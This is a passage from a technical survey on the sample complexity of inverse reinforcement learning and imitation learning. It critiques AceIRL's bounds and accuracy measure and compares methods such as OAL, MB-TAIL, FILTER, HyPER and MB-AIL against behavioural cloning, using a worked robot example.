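If the expert is deterministic, a single answer in a state is enough to determine the first term there, although AceIRL's formula does not use this. If the expert varies its moves, the first term is too small. Suppose the expert makes a certain move one time in ten and the learner has not yet seen it. The true and estimated probabilities differ by only 0.1, but the learner wrongly treats the move as one the expert never makes, so the reward can be off by the whole of A. Zhao and colleagues therefore add H²SA/(Δε)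 episodes to the bound, where Δ is the probability of the expert's rarest move.

### The greedy version

The simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, adds up the uncertainty from the last step backwards:

$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h,\;\;C_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\,\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}.$$

This is RF-UCRL's bound with C in place of its bonus. As in RF-UCRL, the learner always takes the action with the largest E, but it stops when E at the starting state is at most ε/4 instead of ε/2. RF-UCRL's threshold allows for the model's error on two policies, the chosen policy and the optimal one. In IRL, the learner also evaluates both policies under the learned reward instead of the true one, which brings the total to four errors.

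Like the bound in RF-UCRL, E covers every policy, even one that no reasonable reward would recommend.

Lindner and colleagues give a worst-case bound of H⁵SA/ε² samples, where a sample is one step of an episode. With n samples of each combination of step, state and move, an error of about $H/\sqrt n$ per step adds up to $H^2/\sqrt n$ over the episode. Reducing this total to ε takes H⁴/ε² samples for each of the HSA combinations. If rewards can be as large as $R_{\max}$ instead of 1, the errors grow by a factor of $R_{\max}$ and the bound by a factor of $R_{\max}^2$. A learner that samples every combination equally often with a generative model has the same bound. An exploring learner collects H samples per episode, so it needs H⁴SA/ε² episodes, or 3.2 million for the robot.

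### A missing factor of S

Zhao and colleagues point out that this bound is too low. The proof treats V as fixed before the learner collects its data, but the feasible set contains a reward for every possible V. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence, i.e. a bound that holds for all V at once, which costs a factor of S here just as it does in reward-free exploration. The corrected rate is

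$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

plus the term for experts that vary their moves. For the robot, the main term is 64 million, the same as for RF-UCRL and for Zhao and colleagues' own method, RLE.

A lower bound from Jin and colleagues also shows that something is missing. E is supposed to bound the model's error for every policy and every reward, so a learner that stopped after H⁴SA/ε² episodes could plan for any reward. The lower bound for that task is H²S²A/ε², even if the transitions are the same at every step, as AceIRL assumes. In an environment with many more than H² states, AceIRL Greedy would need fewer episodes than the lower bound allows.

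### Looking ahead and ruling out policies

The full version of AceIRL changes the greedy one in two ways. First, it picks the policy that should leave the least uncertainty after a batch. If the learner runs N episodes with a policy π, it can use its model to predict about $N\hat d_h^\pi(s,a)$ further tries of each move. Adding these to $n_h(s,a)$ in the formula for C gives the uncertainty that should remain.

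Suppose the robot has used the left door 100 times and the right door 80 times, and is about to run 120 more episodes. Uncertainty about each door is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n is the number of times the robot has used it. A greedy learner uses the right door in all 120 episodes, which lowers the larger of the two $1/\sqrt n$ values from 0.112 (right door) to 0.1 (left door). A learner that looks ahead uses the right door 70 times and the left door 50 times, so both reach 150 uses and a value of 0.082.

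The second change is to consider only policies that may still be optimal. After each batch, an ordinary IRL algorithm picks one reward $\hat r$ from the estimated feasible set. A policy stays plausible if its value under $\hat r$, calculated in the model, is within $10\epsilon_k$ of the best, where $\epsilon_k$ is the largest total uncertainty along any policy that was plausible before the batch. $\epsilon_k$ starts at $H/10$, so every policy qualifies at first. As the uncertainty falls, policies drop out. If $\hat r$ rewards reaching the kitchen, the value of a policy that spends the episode in the left-hand corridor will eventually be more than $10\epsilon_k$ below the best. From then on, AceIRL ignores uncertainty that matters only for that policy.

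AceIRL combines the two changes by looking for the exploration policy that minimizes the largest uncertainty that will remain about any plausible policy. Standard software can solve this convex optimization problem, but the learner has to solve it again before every batch. Lindner and colleagues name an efficient algorithm that avoids this step as a goal for future work.

How much the second change saves depends on which reward the IRL algorithm picks. Under the zero reward, all policies are equally good, so none would ever be eliminated. A reward that strongly favours the expert's actions would quickly eliminate most other policies.

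The restriction also weakens the guarantee, which now covers only one feasible reward instead of the whole feasible set. The proof that the restriction excludes no relevant policy assumes that the true reward differs from $\hat r$ by at most C. This holds for the feasible reward with the same V and A as $\hat r$. Other feasible rewards can differ from $\hat r$ by much more even when the learner has perfect data, as with the rewards of an expert that likes the kitchen and one that likes the workshop.

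### Which gaps count

For the full version, Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples is at most the smaller of the worst-case bound and

$$\frac{H^4SA}{\text{gap}^2}\left(\frac{\epsilon_{\text{last}}}{\epsilon}\right)^2,\qquad \text{gap}=\min_{s,a,h}\big|A^*_h(s,a)\big| .$$

Here $A^*_h(s,a)$ is the advantage of a move, which is zero for the best move in a state and negative for worse ones. Its size is the value lost by making that move once. The larger this loss, the less precisely the learner has to know the move's consequences to rule it out. $\epsilon_{\text{last}}$ is the uncertainty just before the final batch. The ratio in brackets stays moderate when batches are small, because $\epsilon_{\text{last}}$ is then close to the stopping level, but it can be large when batches are large, because the learner may go far past that level.

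If the gap and the ratio were both 1, the robot would need 800,000 samples, or 80,000 episodes. The worst-case bound as published requires 3.2 million episodes, 40 times as many.

The theorem takes the minimum over all moves, but every state has at least one optimal move, whose advantage is zero. The gap is therefore always zero, which makes the second bound infinite and leaves only the worst-case bound. The second bound is useful only if the minimum is taken over suboptimal moves alone.

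That correction alone does not fix the theorem. The proof requires the uncertainty about each move to fall below a multiple of that move's advantage, which is impossible for an optimal move with finite data. With small batches, the corrected formula would also hardly depend on ε, whereas AceIRL's stopping rule does. The uncertainty at the starting state alone has to fall below ε/4, which takes on the order of H²/ε² episodes. A correct bound would need a separate term for the moves that optimal policies make. A learner may not need to measure a clearly bad move precisely, but the theorem does not establish how much this saves.

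### Results in simulation

Lindner and colleagues compared both versions with a learner that moves at random. Each learner could consult a deterministic expert and used maximum entropy IRL, a standard algorithm, to pick the reward. They then counted the samples each learner needed to produce a policy with normalized regret below 0.4. Normalized regret is how far the policy's return falls short of the best policy's, divided by the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

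Their Four Paths environment has a centre and four paths of ten states each, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Each direction has its own failure rate of up to 30%, and a failed move takes the learner the opposite way. The learner earns a reward of 1 for each step at the end of one path, chosen at random. Double Chain is the chain of 31 states on which Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL. The table gives averages over 50 random seeds.

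| Environment | Episodes per batch | Random | Greedy | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths | 100 | 17,840 | 32,760 | 14,080 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain | 100 | 23,640 | 22,200 | 15,440 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 |
| Random environments | 1 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
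| Chain | 1 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid world | 1 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

With batches of 50 episodes, the full version needed about 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain. Much of this advantage disappeared when the learner updated its policy less often. With batches of 200, the difference from random exploration could be due to chance in Four Paths and was only slightly larger than chance would explain in Double Chain. The larger batches had a greater effect on the greedy version, which needed over twice as many samples as it did with batches of 50.

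The methods hardly differ in the last three environments. These environments have only six to nine states, and in the chain and the grid world each episode starts in a random place, so a learner sees most of the environment whatever it does.

Lindner and colleagues also tested a learner with a generative model that sampled every combination equally often. It needed 1,900 samples in Four Paths and 1,980 in Double Chain, while the full version of AceIRL needed nearly six times as many. The two have the same bounds, so the extra samples needed to reach a state appear only in the constants. The bounds are very loose at this scale. An agent can earn at most about 10 per episode from the goal in Four Paths, so a normalized regret of 0.4 corresponds to an ε of at most 4. Even without the missing factor of S, the worst-case formula then gives 33 million samples, about 3,000 times as many as the full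 version of AceIRL needed in the experiment.

### A stand-in for reward-free exploration

Lindner and colleagues call RF-UCRL "essentially analogous" to AceIRL Greedy. Both explore wherever the model's estimate of some policy could be wrong, and neither uses the expert's answers to choose where to explore. Comparing AceIRL Greedy with the full version is therefore the closest these results come to testing what a learner gains by using those answers to guide exploration. On this reading, guidance saves 55% of the samples in Four Paths and 29% in Double Chain.

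However, the comparison is unfair to reward-free exploration. RF-UCRL updates its policy after every episode, while AceIRL Greedy had to repeat each policy at least 50 times. This probably explains why AceIRL Greedy did worse than random exploration in Four Paths, but no results with single-episode batches in the two larger environments are available to confirm it. Looking ahead would also have helped a learner without an expert, as it did when Lindner and colleagues added it to reward-free exploration. They did not test AceIRL with only one of its two changes, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from ruling out policies, the only change that uses the expert.

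The cap on C may also have disadvantaged the greedy version. With the published constants, C stays at its maximum in Four Paths until the learner has made a move at a given step about 200 times. Lindner and colleagues leave the cap out of the optimization problem for the full version, but do not say whether they kept it in the greedy version.

Finally, the test measures only whether each learner finds one good policy, using regret under the true reward. The greedy version spends part of its data preparing for other rewards, and the test doesn't measure whether that preparation succeeded. Even for finding one good policy, the test omits an obvious baseline, a learner that records the expert's answers and follows them. This learner would probably get below a regret of 0.4 with far fewer samples than AceIRL, since it would soon know which path to take.

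### An accuracy measure that ignores the environment

The most serious objection of Zhao and colleagues concerns what AceIRL's guarantee promises. Lindner and colleagues call the estimated feasible set accurate if it meets two conditions:

- For every truly feasible reward, the estimated set contains a reward whose best plans in the model are within ε of optimal under the true one.
- For every reward in the estimated set, there is a truly feasible reward under which its best plans are within ε of optimal.

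The conference version of *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* required this accuracy in every state and at every step, which an exploring learner cannot guarantee for states it cannot reach. A corrected version measures accuracy only from the starting state.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the error is zero whenever the learner knows the expert's policy, however wrong its model is. For a deterministic expert, the estimated set always contains the reward that gives 1 for each move the expert makes and 0 for all others, whatever the model. The best plan under this reward is to copy the expert, which is optimal under every truly feasible reward, so the first condition holds. The second condition always holds because the zero reward is truly feasible and makes every plan optimal.

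In one counterexample, every move leads to state 1 in reality but to state 2 in the model, and the expert always makes the same move. The error is zero by AceIRL's measure but at least 1 by the distance between reward mappings. RLE keeps the distance between mappings small, and with the same number of episodes it also satisfies AceIRL's measure.

AceIRL's measure would therefore miss the mistake in the earlier kitchen example, where the learner underestimated how often leaving works. The recovered reward explains the expert's behavior in the learner's model but not in the real environment, and AceIRL's measure always combines the learned reward with the learned model.

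With the factor of S restored, AceIRL Greedy's stopping rule makes the model accurate for every policy, so its rewards are accurate too. This is more than the measure requires. The full version of AceIRL controls the error only for plausible policies, so it may save episodes by leaving the model inaccurate in places the expert avoids. That inaccuracy matters if someone uses the reward with different dynamics, a case the experiments do not test.

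### An expert who must be available throughout

AceIRL queries the expert for its move in every state it visits, so its 10,780 samples in Four Paths also require 10,780 answers from the expert. Many of these are for states the expert would never visit on its own. A fixed set of demonstrations cannot provide those answers. If the expert always walks to the carrot, its demonstrations do not show what it would do halfway along the path to the treasure.

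Labelling someone else's episodes can also be awkward for a person. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where it is more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to name the right action for many unrelated snapshots. In that paper the learner knows the dynamics and chooses only where each demonstration starts. The paper also shows how targeting uncertainty can fail. An earlier method requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a grid world with a "jail" that nobody can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert picks one at random, and the method can keep requesting demonstrations there forever without learning anything. The paper's own method instead requests the demonstrations expected to reveal most about where the learner's current policy makes serious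 mistakes.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Ramponi co-wrote, the learner chooses the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates. This can distinguish rewards that no amount of exploration in one environment could. For example, the expert that prefers the workshop still earns 0.7 for trying to stay in the kitchen. If someone repairs the robot's wheels so that leaving always works, leaving is worth 1 and staying only 0.8, so this expert now leaves, while one that likes the kitchen still stays.

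The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough, it chooses the environment where a demonstration should add the most information. In experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. It has to compute optimal policies for every available environment, so it needs a model of each one. Reward-free exploration could provide any missing models.

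## How much exploration is needed only to match the expert?

With enough demonstrations, a learner that only has to match the expert does not need to explore, although one that must judge every reward still does. Methods that explore only a little should be possible, as a middle ground between copying the demonstrations and exploring everywhere. The proof for the two-stage method suggests this too, since it uses the model's accuracy for only two policies, the expert's and the learner's final one.

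### The price of a demonstration

A clone of a deterministic expert can err only in states that the demonstrations missed. With N demonstrations, it reaches such states in at most about SH/N of its episodes, as in the analysis of the split estimate, and loses at most H in each of them. The imitation gap is therefore at most of the order of SH²/N. Behavioural cloning needs H²S/ε demonstrations, or 4,000 for the robot on its 20 cells, and no exploration episodes.

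Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can do better from demonstrations alone. In a state missing from the demonstrations, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action would lead, so it has to guess. In the environments they construct for the proof, a wrong guess spoils the rest of the episode.

MB-TAIL, the two-stage method, needs about 1,265 demonstrations but runs 6.4 million episodes, or about 2,300 episodes for each of the 2,735 demonstrations it saves. This ratio is roughly HSA/ε, so it rises tenfold if the learner has to be ten times as accurate. Running 2,300 episodes in a fast simulator may cost less than a minute of an expert's time, but on a real robot, at one minute per episode, it would take about a day and a half.

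Exploring to reduce the number of demonstrations is less attractive when the expert is stochastic. Cloning's guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than it is for a deterministic expert, and the best bound that Rajaraman and colleagues give for a learner that knows the transitions is no better than the one for cloning. Their results therefore do not show that knowing the transitions saves any demonstrations for stochastic experts.

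### Letting the expert show the way

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a learner with a teacher never needs to explore on purpose. They were working on an autonomous helicopter, and their first crash happened during exploration. A human pilot had moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to test the limits of flight, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Their learner only ever flies what it currently believes to be the best policy:

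1. Record the expert's demonstrations and the average reward they earn.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the data so far.
3. Plan the best policy in this model and run it for a batch of episodes.
4. If it does about as well as the expert, stop. Otherwise add the new episodes to the data and go back to step 2.

The method works because every failure reveals an error in the model. With enough demonstrations, the model predicts the value of the expert's own policy accurately, and it continues to do so as more data are added. The planner could have chosen the expert's policy, so the policy it chose must be at least as good according to the model. If that policy does clearly worse in reality, the model has overestimated its value. In the robot example with ε = 0.5, such a policy must then reach a badly estimated move in at least one episode in 320. The new data help to correct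 that estimate, and there are only finitely many moves to correct.

The robot therefore enters the left-hand corridor only if its model predicts something good there. If the corridor is a dead end, the robot learns this and stays away. It never learns about places that look unpromising, but it doesn't need to if it only has to match the expert.

The guarantee is polynomial, but ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires H⁵S³A/ε³ demonstrations, or 26 billion for the robot, even though it assumes that the wheels slip in the same way at every step. It also allows for as many rounds, each with 400 episodes. The proof is loose because it effectively counts only one episode per round as a chance to find an error, but the number of demonstrations alone makes cloning the better choice.

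Abbeel and Ng also assume that the learner knows the reward. The argument should carry over to an unknown reward if the learner plays the imitation game in its current model instead of planning. The demonstrations make the model accurate for the expert's policy, so some policy matches them in the model. If the learner runs the policy it finds and its visits differ from the expert's, the model must be wrong somewhere that policy visits. Such a learner would make its model accurate for the expert's policy and its own, but not for most others. Turning this into a competitive bound would take a much sharper proof.

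### Exploring and imitating at the same time

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, do encourage exploration, but only in the service of the reward that currently separates the learner from the expert. Their algorithm, OAL, repeats these steps (they work with costs, restated here as rewards):

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Use the model to estimate how often this policy makes each move.
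3. Calculate the value $Q_h(s,a)$ of each move in the model under the current reward, with a bonus for moves the learner has rarely tried.
4. Multiply the probability of each move by $e^{\eta Q_h(s,a)}$, where η is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Update the reward as in the imitation game, but keep it between 0 and 1.
6. Add the new episode to the model.

Each round only evaluates a policy and adjusts it slightly, which takes less computation than solving a planning problem.

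Shani and colleagues measure success by regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the expert over all K episodes under the least favourable reward. With N demonstrations, they prove that

$$\max_r\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^E}(r)-V^{\pi_k}(r)\big)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}\;+\;K\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{N}} .$$

Dividing by K gives the average gap per episode, which is also the gap of a learner that picks one of its K policies at random and uses it from then on. The first term falls to ε after

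$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

or 64 million for the robot. The second term comes from errors in estimating the expert's behaviour and requires H³SA/ε² demonstrations, or 320,000.

Both numbers are higher than those for MB-TAIL, but this doesn't show that OAL is the worse method. OAL needs more demonstrations because it counts the expert's visits and bounds the error with the same loose argument that led to the figure of 320,000 for CATY-IRL, not because of how it explores. The proof only needs an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure, so OAL could use the split estimate from MB-TAIL and, if the expert is deterministic, also need only about 1,265 demonstrations.

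The extra factor of H in the number of episodes may also be an artifact of the proof, and a variance argument like the one behind RF-Express might remove it. OAL doesn't have to plan for every reward, so it could actually need even fewer episodes than MB-TAIL.

OAL's guarantee, unlike that of the two-stage method, also covers performance during learning, so the learner is within ε of the expert on average over its 64 million episodes. A learner that explores without a reward may behave badly in all 6.4 million of its episodes. For a car that learns in traffic, this difference could matter more than needing ten times as many episodes.

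Shani and colleagues argue that a learner with a teacher can do without exploration only when demonstrations are plentiful, on the order of 1/ε³. With few demonstrations, the model can be wrong even in states that the expert visits. They tested OAL with and without its bonus in a small environment, for various numbers of demonstrations and with 400 random seeds each. Regret was consistently lower with the bonus, even when the model started with the transitions from the demonstrations. This is good evidence that deliberate exploration can help even when the only goal is to imitate the expert, at least when performance during learning counts.

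### Starting from the expert's states

Demonstrations also show which states a good policy visits often. Swamy and colleagues use this by starting the learner's episodes in states the expert visited.

They explain the benefit with the environment behind their bound of $A^H$ interactions, a tree in which each move leads to a different branch. After ten steps, the robot ends at one of about a million leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and the true reward is 1 at the leaf it reaches and 0 everywhere else. A reinforcement learning algorithm that starts at the top gets no reward until it happens to reach that leaf, so it may have to try them all.

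If the robot can start in the state that the expert reached after nine moves, it needs at most four tries to find the best last move. It can then start one step earlier, try the four moves there and continue with the last move it already found. Working back through all ten moves takes at most 40 tries. MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), one of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms, also works backwards, but it draws its starting states at random from the expert's states and picks a new adversarial reward at each step.

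The exponential saving is relative to methods that don't use the demonstrations when searching for a policy. Behavioral cloning solves the same tree with one demonstration and no search.

The published bound is no improvement for environments with few states either. If each step of MMDP has an average error of $\bar\epsilon$, measured per unit of remaining time, the final gap can be as large as $H^2\bar\epsilon$, so the robot needs $\bar\epsilon$ = 0.005 to bring the gap down to 0.5. The bound then gives H²A²/$\bar\epsilon^2$ = 64 million episodes for each of the ten steps. The logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards, which here depends on S, multiplies this by at least 28. The bound is useful in large environments where the learner can restrict itself to a manageable set of policies.

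The factor of H² is the same as in cloning, and Swamy and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for MMDP, because a single early mistake can ruin an episode. But MMDP can do better where mistakes are recoverable. Suppose a road has three lanes, the robot has to stay out of the bottom one, and the expert always drives in the middle. If the robot's policy for the second step sometimes swerves down a lane, a clone that copies the expert's first move will sometimes end up in the bottom lane. MMDP runs each episode to the end, so it can learn to move up first, and a later swerve then takes the robot only to the middle lane.

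A practical version, FILTER, starts some episodes from states the expert visited and the rest from the usual starting point. Swamy and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations, adding random actions to the walking tasks because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER did better than cloning and ordinary adversarial imitation on four of the five tasks. Starting half the episodes from the expert's states worked best for walking, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes.

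FILTER needs an environment that can reset the learner to a chosen state. Most simulators can do this, but nobody can restart a real robot halfway through a jump. A simulator that can reset to any state is already a generative model, and a learner on 20 cells with a generative model has no exploration problem.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the resets. They observe that the imitation game does not require the best policy for each reward. Let $r_t$ be the reward and $\pi_t$ the policy in round t of T, and let $\bar\pi$ pick one of these policies at random. Then, for the expert's true reward r,

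$$V^{\pi^E}(r)-V^{\bar\pi}(r)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{\pi^E}(r_t)-V^{\pi_t}(r_t)\big)+\frac{\text{regret of the reward player}}{T}.$$

The first term is small if the policies do about as well as the expert on average. The expert may be far from optimal for an artificial reward $r_t$, so a learner that looks for an optimal policy may explore states the expert would never visit.

Ren and colleagues use hybrid reinforcement learning for this easier task, training on a mixture of the learner's own data and the expert's. Their algorithm HyPE uses the mixture to estimate the values of moves. HyPER uses it to fit a model, then starts from the expert's states inside the model, where resets are always possible. Like the two-stage method, HyPER plans in a learned model, but its data come from the states that the expert and the learner's recent policies visit. HyPE's guarantee relies on strong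 assumptions about the environment, and HyPER's contains the square root of the model's error multiplied by H², so neither gives a number of episodes to compare with the robot's 6.4 million.

In simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and added noise, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than FILTER, cloning and the other methods tested. HyPE ran for a million steps and HyPER for 150,000. In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. FILTER and the other interactive baselines earned no reward, while cloning did fairly well. (FILTER's good results in the earlier maze tests came from a version that also trained on the expert's data.) HyPE earned some reward but did worse than cloning unless it could also restart from the expert's states. HyPER outperformed cloning without restarting in the real environment, and it matched cloning after about a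 tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts needed.

### Starting from a copy of the expert

Instead of starting from the expert's states, a learner can start with a clone of the expert and improve it by adversarial imitation. In practice this helps little, because the clone usually gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward, which still starts out random and so changes a good policy in arbitrary ways.

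They therefore also derive the first reward from the clone, as the logarithm of the probability it gives each move. If it makes one move 80% of the time and another 20%, the common move earns about 1.39 more. This is justified if the expert's probability of choosing a move grows exponentially with the move's value. The logarithm then equals the true reward plus the expected change in a score attached to each state. Over an episode these changes cancel out, apart from the score of the starting state, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same as under the true reward. Xu and colleagues call their method CoPT-AIL. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove a smaller imitation gap with pretraining than without it, and they report better results than existing adversarial methods.

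Their formulas only partly support the diagnosis. With 1,265 demonstrations, a clone of the robot's expert is within about 1.6 of the expert under any reward, including a random one. The error due to the first reward is therefore at most about 3.2/K after K rounds, while their bound on the error due to the first policy is about 25/√K, which is larger in every round. The analysis of training that starts from only a clone also assumes that the learner can calculate the exact values of its policies in every round. It shows how a good start could shorten training, but not how many episodes it saves.

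### How little interaction could be enough?

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (October 2025) gives both upper and lower bounds. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, learns a model of the environment while it imitates the expert. After each episode, it updates the reward as in the imitation game and keeps every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted value. Overestimating this value does little lasting harm, because running the policy will expose the error.

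The bounds assume that an episode's rewards add up to at most 1 and that transitions are the same at every step. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of candidate models and $\mathcal R$ the set of candidate rewards. The largest variance of an episode's total reward is σ² over all policies and $\sigma_E^2$ for the expert. The main terms are

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma^2\,d_E\log|\mathcal P|}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

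where $d_E$, the eluder dimension, measures how many separate moves the learner may have to observe before it can predict the rest.

For the robot, ε becomes 0.05, the variances are at most 1/4, $d_E$ is at most about SA = 80, and $\log|\mathcal P|$ is about S²A = 1,600. This gives 12.8 million episodes, whereas reward-free exploration with unchanging transitions takes 640,000. If everything were deterministic, the main term would vanish, but the smaller terms would still come to about 2.6 million episodes. Such a general bound is better suited to environments where a few parameters describe the dynamics.

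The number of demonstrations is more promising when the possible rewards are restricted. If rewards can be anything, $\log|\mathcal R|$ is about 80 and the robot needs 8,000 demonstrations, twice as many as cloning. If rewards are weighted sums of three known features, it needs about 300. Cloning cannot use this knowledge because it copies moves without using rewards. With a single candidate reward, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and requires no demonstrations.

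In the other direction, the paper constructs an environment where the first move decides whether the learner reaches a state with a reward or a dead end. The best first move depends on a hidden pattern in the dynamics and on another in the reward. The proof shows that any learner with N demonstrations needs at least on the order of

$$N\ge\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K\ge\frac{\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal P|)^2e^{-N}}{\epsilon^2},$$

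where K is the number of episodes it runs. The factor $e^{-N}$ means that each further demonstration reduces the required interaction to about 37% of what it was. Suppose σ² = 1/4, ε = 0.005, and $\log|\mathcal P|$ and $\log|\mathcal R|$ are both 30. Without demonstrations the bound on K is 9 million episodes. With ten it is about 400, and with 17 it is less than one.

However, a learner has to satisfy both bounds. The first requires 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations in this example, and even a hundredth of that number would reduce the bound on K to almost zero. Another term in the theorem fades more slowly, but here it comes to at most a few thousand episodes, and it shrinks along with ε. The paper concludes that MB-AIL's use of interaction is close to optimal when demonstrations are scarce, but with so few demonstrations, no learner could reach the required accuracy in this environment. The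 theorem therefore doesn't show that successful imitation takes a number of episodes that grows like 1/ε².

For environments with few states, one can get a more informative limit from the result of Rajaraman and colleagues that a learner can still have a gap of the order of SH²/N after consulting the expert throughout N episodes. Such a learner could follow the expert's answers in some episodes, which produces demonstrations, and explore in the others. It is therefore at least as well off as a learner with a fixed set of demonstrations that runs the remaining episodes itself. It follows that, up to a constant,

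$$\text{demonstrations}+\text{own episodes}\;\ge\;\frac{H^2S}{\epsilon}.$$

The robot's demonstrations and its own episodes must total at least 4,000. With 1,265 demonstrations, it has to run at least about 2,700 episodes, or one for each demonstration it saves. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to replace one demonstration is therefore between one and about 2,300. The other bounds in this section don't narrow this range.

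*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds that consulting the expert, though it does not help in that worst case, does help when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. An expert may choose between equally good moves by arbitrary habit. A learner that clones the expert has to reproduce this habit in every state, even though the values of the moves can be much simpler to describe. The paper's algorithm, OVI, succeeds if it can represent the expert's values and ask the expert for moves in the states OVI reaches. The paper also proves that being able to represent these values is not enough when the learner has only recorded demonstrations, without further assumptions.

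OVI reduces what the learner has to represent, but not how much it has to explore. In experiments, it beat cloning and the other methods tested by the widest margin when its neural network was much smaller than the expert's. For the robot, however, OVI's bound comes to at least 16 billion questions, compared with 4,000 demonstrations for cloning.

### What the simulations suggest

In experiments, MB-AIL needed far less interaction than any of these bounds. It received 64 demonstrations in each of three simulated walking tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark. The table gives total rewards averaged over three random seeds. GAIL is a widely used adversarial method, and OPT-AIL is a more recent one that does not learn a model.

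| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,609 | 4,637 | 5,885 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,857 | 2,697 | 343 |
| GAIL | 3,212 | 3,777 | 1,614 |
| OPT-AIL | 3,439 | 4,238 | 2,014 |
| MB-AIL | 3,451 | 4,170 | 5,816 |
| Steps needed by OPT-AIL | 210,000 | 320,000 | 220,000 |
| Steps needed by MB-AIL | 60,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL and OPT-AIL did about equally well in Hopper and Walker2d, but MB-AIL used about a third as many steps. In Humanoid, comparing steps alone understates MB-AIL's advantage, because OPT-AIL levelled off at about a third of the expert's reward while MB-AIL nearly matched the expert.

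An episode in these tasks lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 90,000 steps amount to 90 full episodes, or more if the robot falls over early. With 64 demonstrations in Humanoid, cloning earned 6% of the expert's reward, while a learner that also practiced for roughly that long earned 99%. The difference depends partly on how well the clone was trained. Ren and colleagues also used 64 demonstrations on MuJoCo walking tasks, and they added noise because cloning can match the expert without it. Measuring directly how much practice each demonstration saves would require varying the number of demonstrations and counting the episodes each learner then needs. The MuJoCo tests of MB-AIL use 64 throughout.

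## Does the two-stage method work when there are too many states to count?

If the robot recorded its position to the millimetre instead of by cell, S would run into the millions, and a bound of H³S²A/ε² episodes would be useless. The robot would almost never see the same state twice, so it could learn nothing by counting where each move led from each state. It has to apply what it learns in one state to others, which requires an assumption about how states resemble each other.

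### What a linear MDP assumes

Theorists often start with the linear MDP. The learner knows d features $\phi_1(s,a),\dots,\phi_d(s,a)$ of every move, and both the transitions and the rewards are linear in them:

$$p_h(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_{h,i}.$$

The learner does not know μ or θ. Suppose a robot moves around a building with five rooms, and the features of a move are the probabilities that the robot ends up in each room. Then $\mu_{h,i}$ is the probability distribution over its position within room i, given that it ends up there. The number of features, d, is 5 no matter how many positions the rooms contain.

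The assumption is strong because the landing point within a room must not depend on where the robot came from. A robot that rolls a centimetre at a time always lands close to where it started, so it would need far more than five features. Any environment with few states is a linear MDP with one feature for each state and action, so d = 80 for the robot on 20 cells.

In return, the average value of the next state becomes simple for any function V:

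$$\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\Big(\sum_{s'}\mu_{h,i}(s')V(s')\Big).$$

The d numbers in brackets are the same for every move. In the building, they are the average values of arriving in each of the five rooms. The learner can estimate them by linear regression, however many positions there are.

### Exploring directions instead of states

The learner also needs a replacement for the number of times it has tried a move. It adds up the features of its past moves in a matrix $\Lambda_h=I+\sum_k\phi_k\phi_k^\top$ and measures its uncertainty about a move by

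$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)} .$$

With one feature for each state and action, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after n tries of that action in that state. When states and actions share features, trying some moves also reduces the uncertainty about moves the learner has never made. Suppose there are two rooms, and the robot has made 99 moves that certainly lead to the first and three that certainly lead to the second. Its uncertainty is 0.1 for another move that certainly leads to the first room and 0.5 for another that certainly leads to the second. For an untried move that leads to either room with equal probability, it is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/4), or about 0.25.

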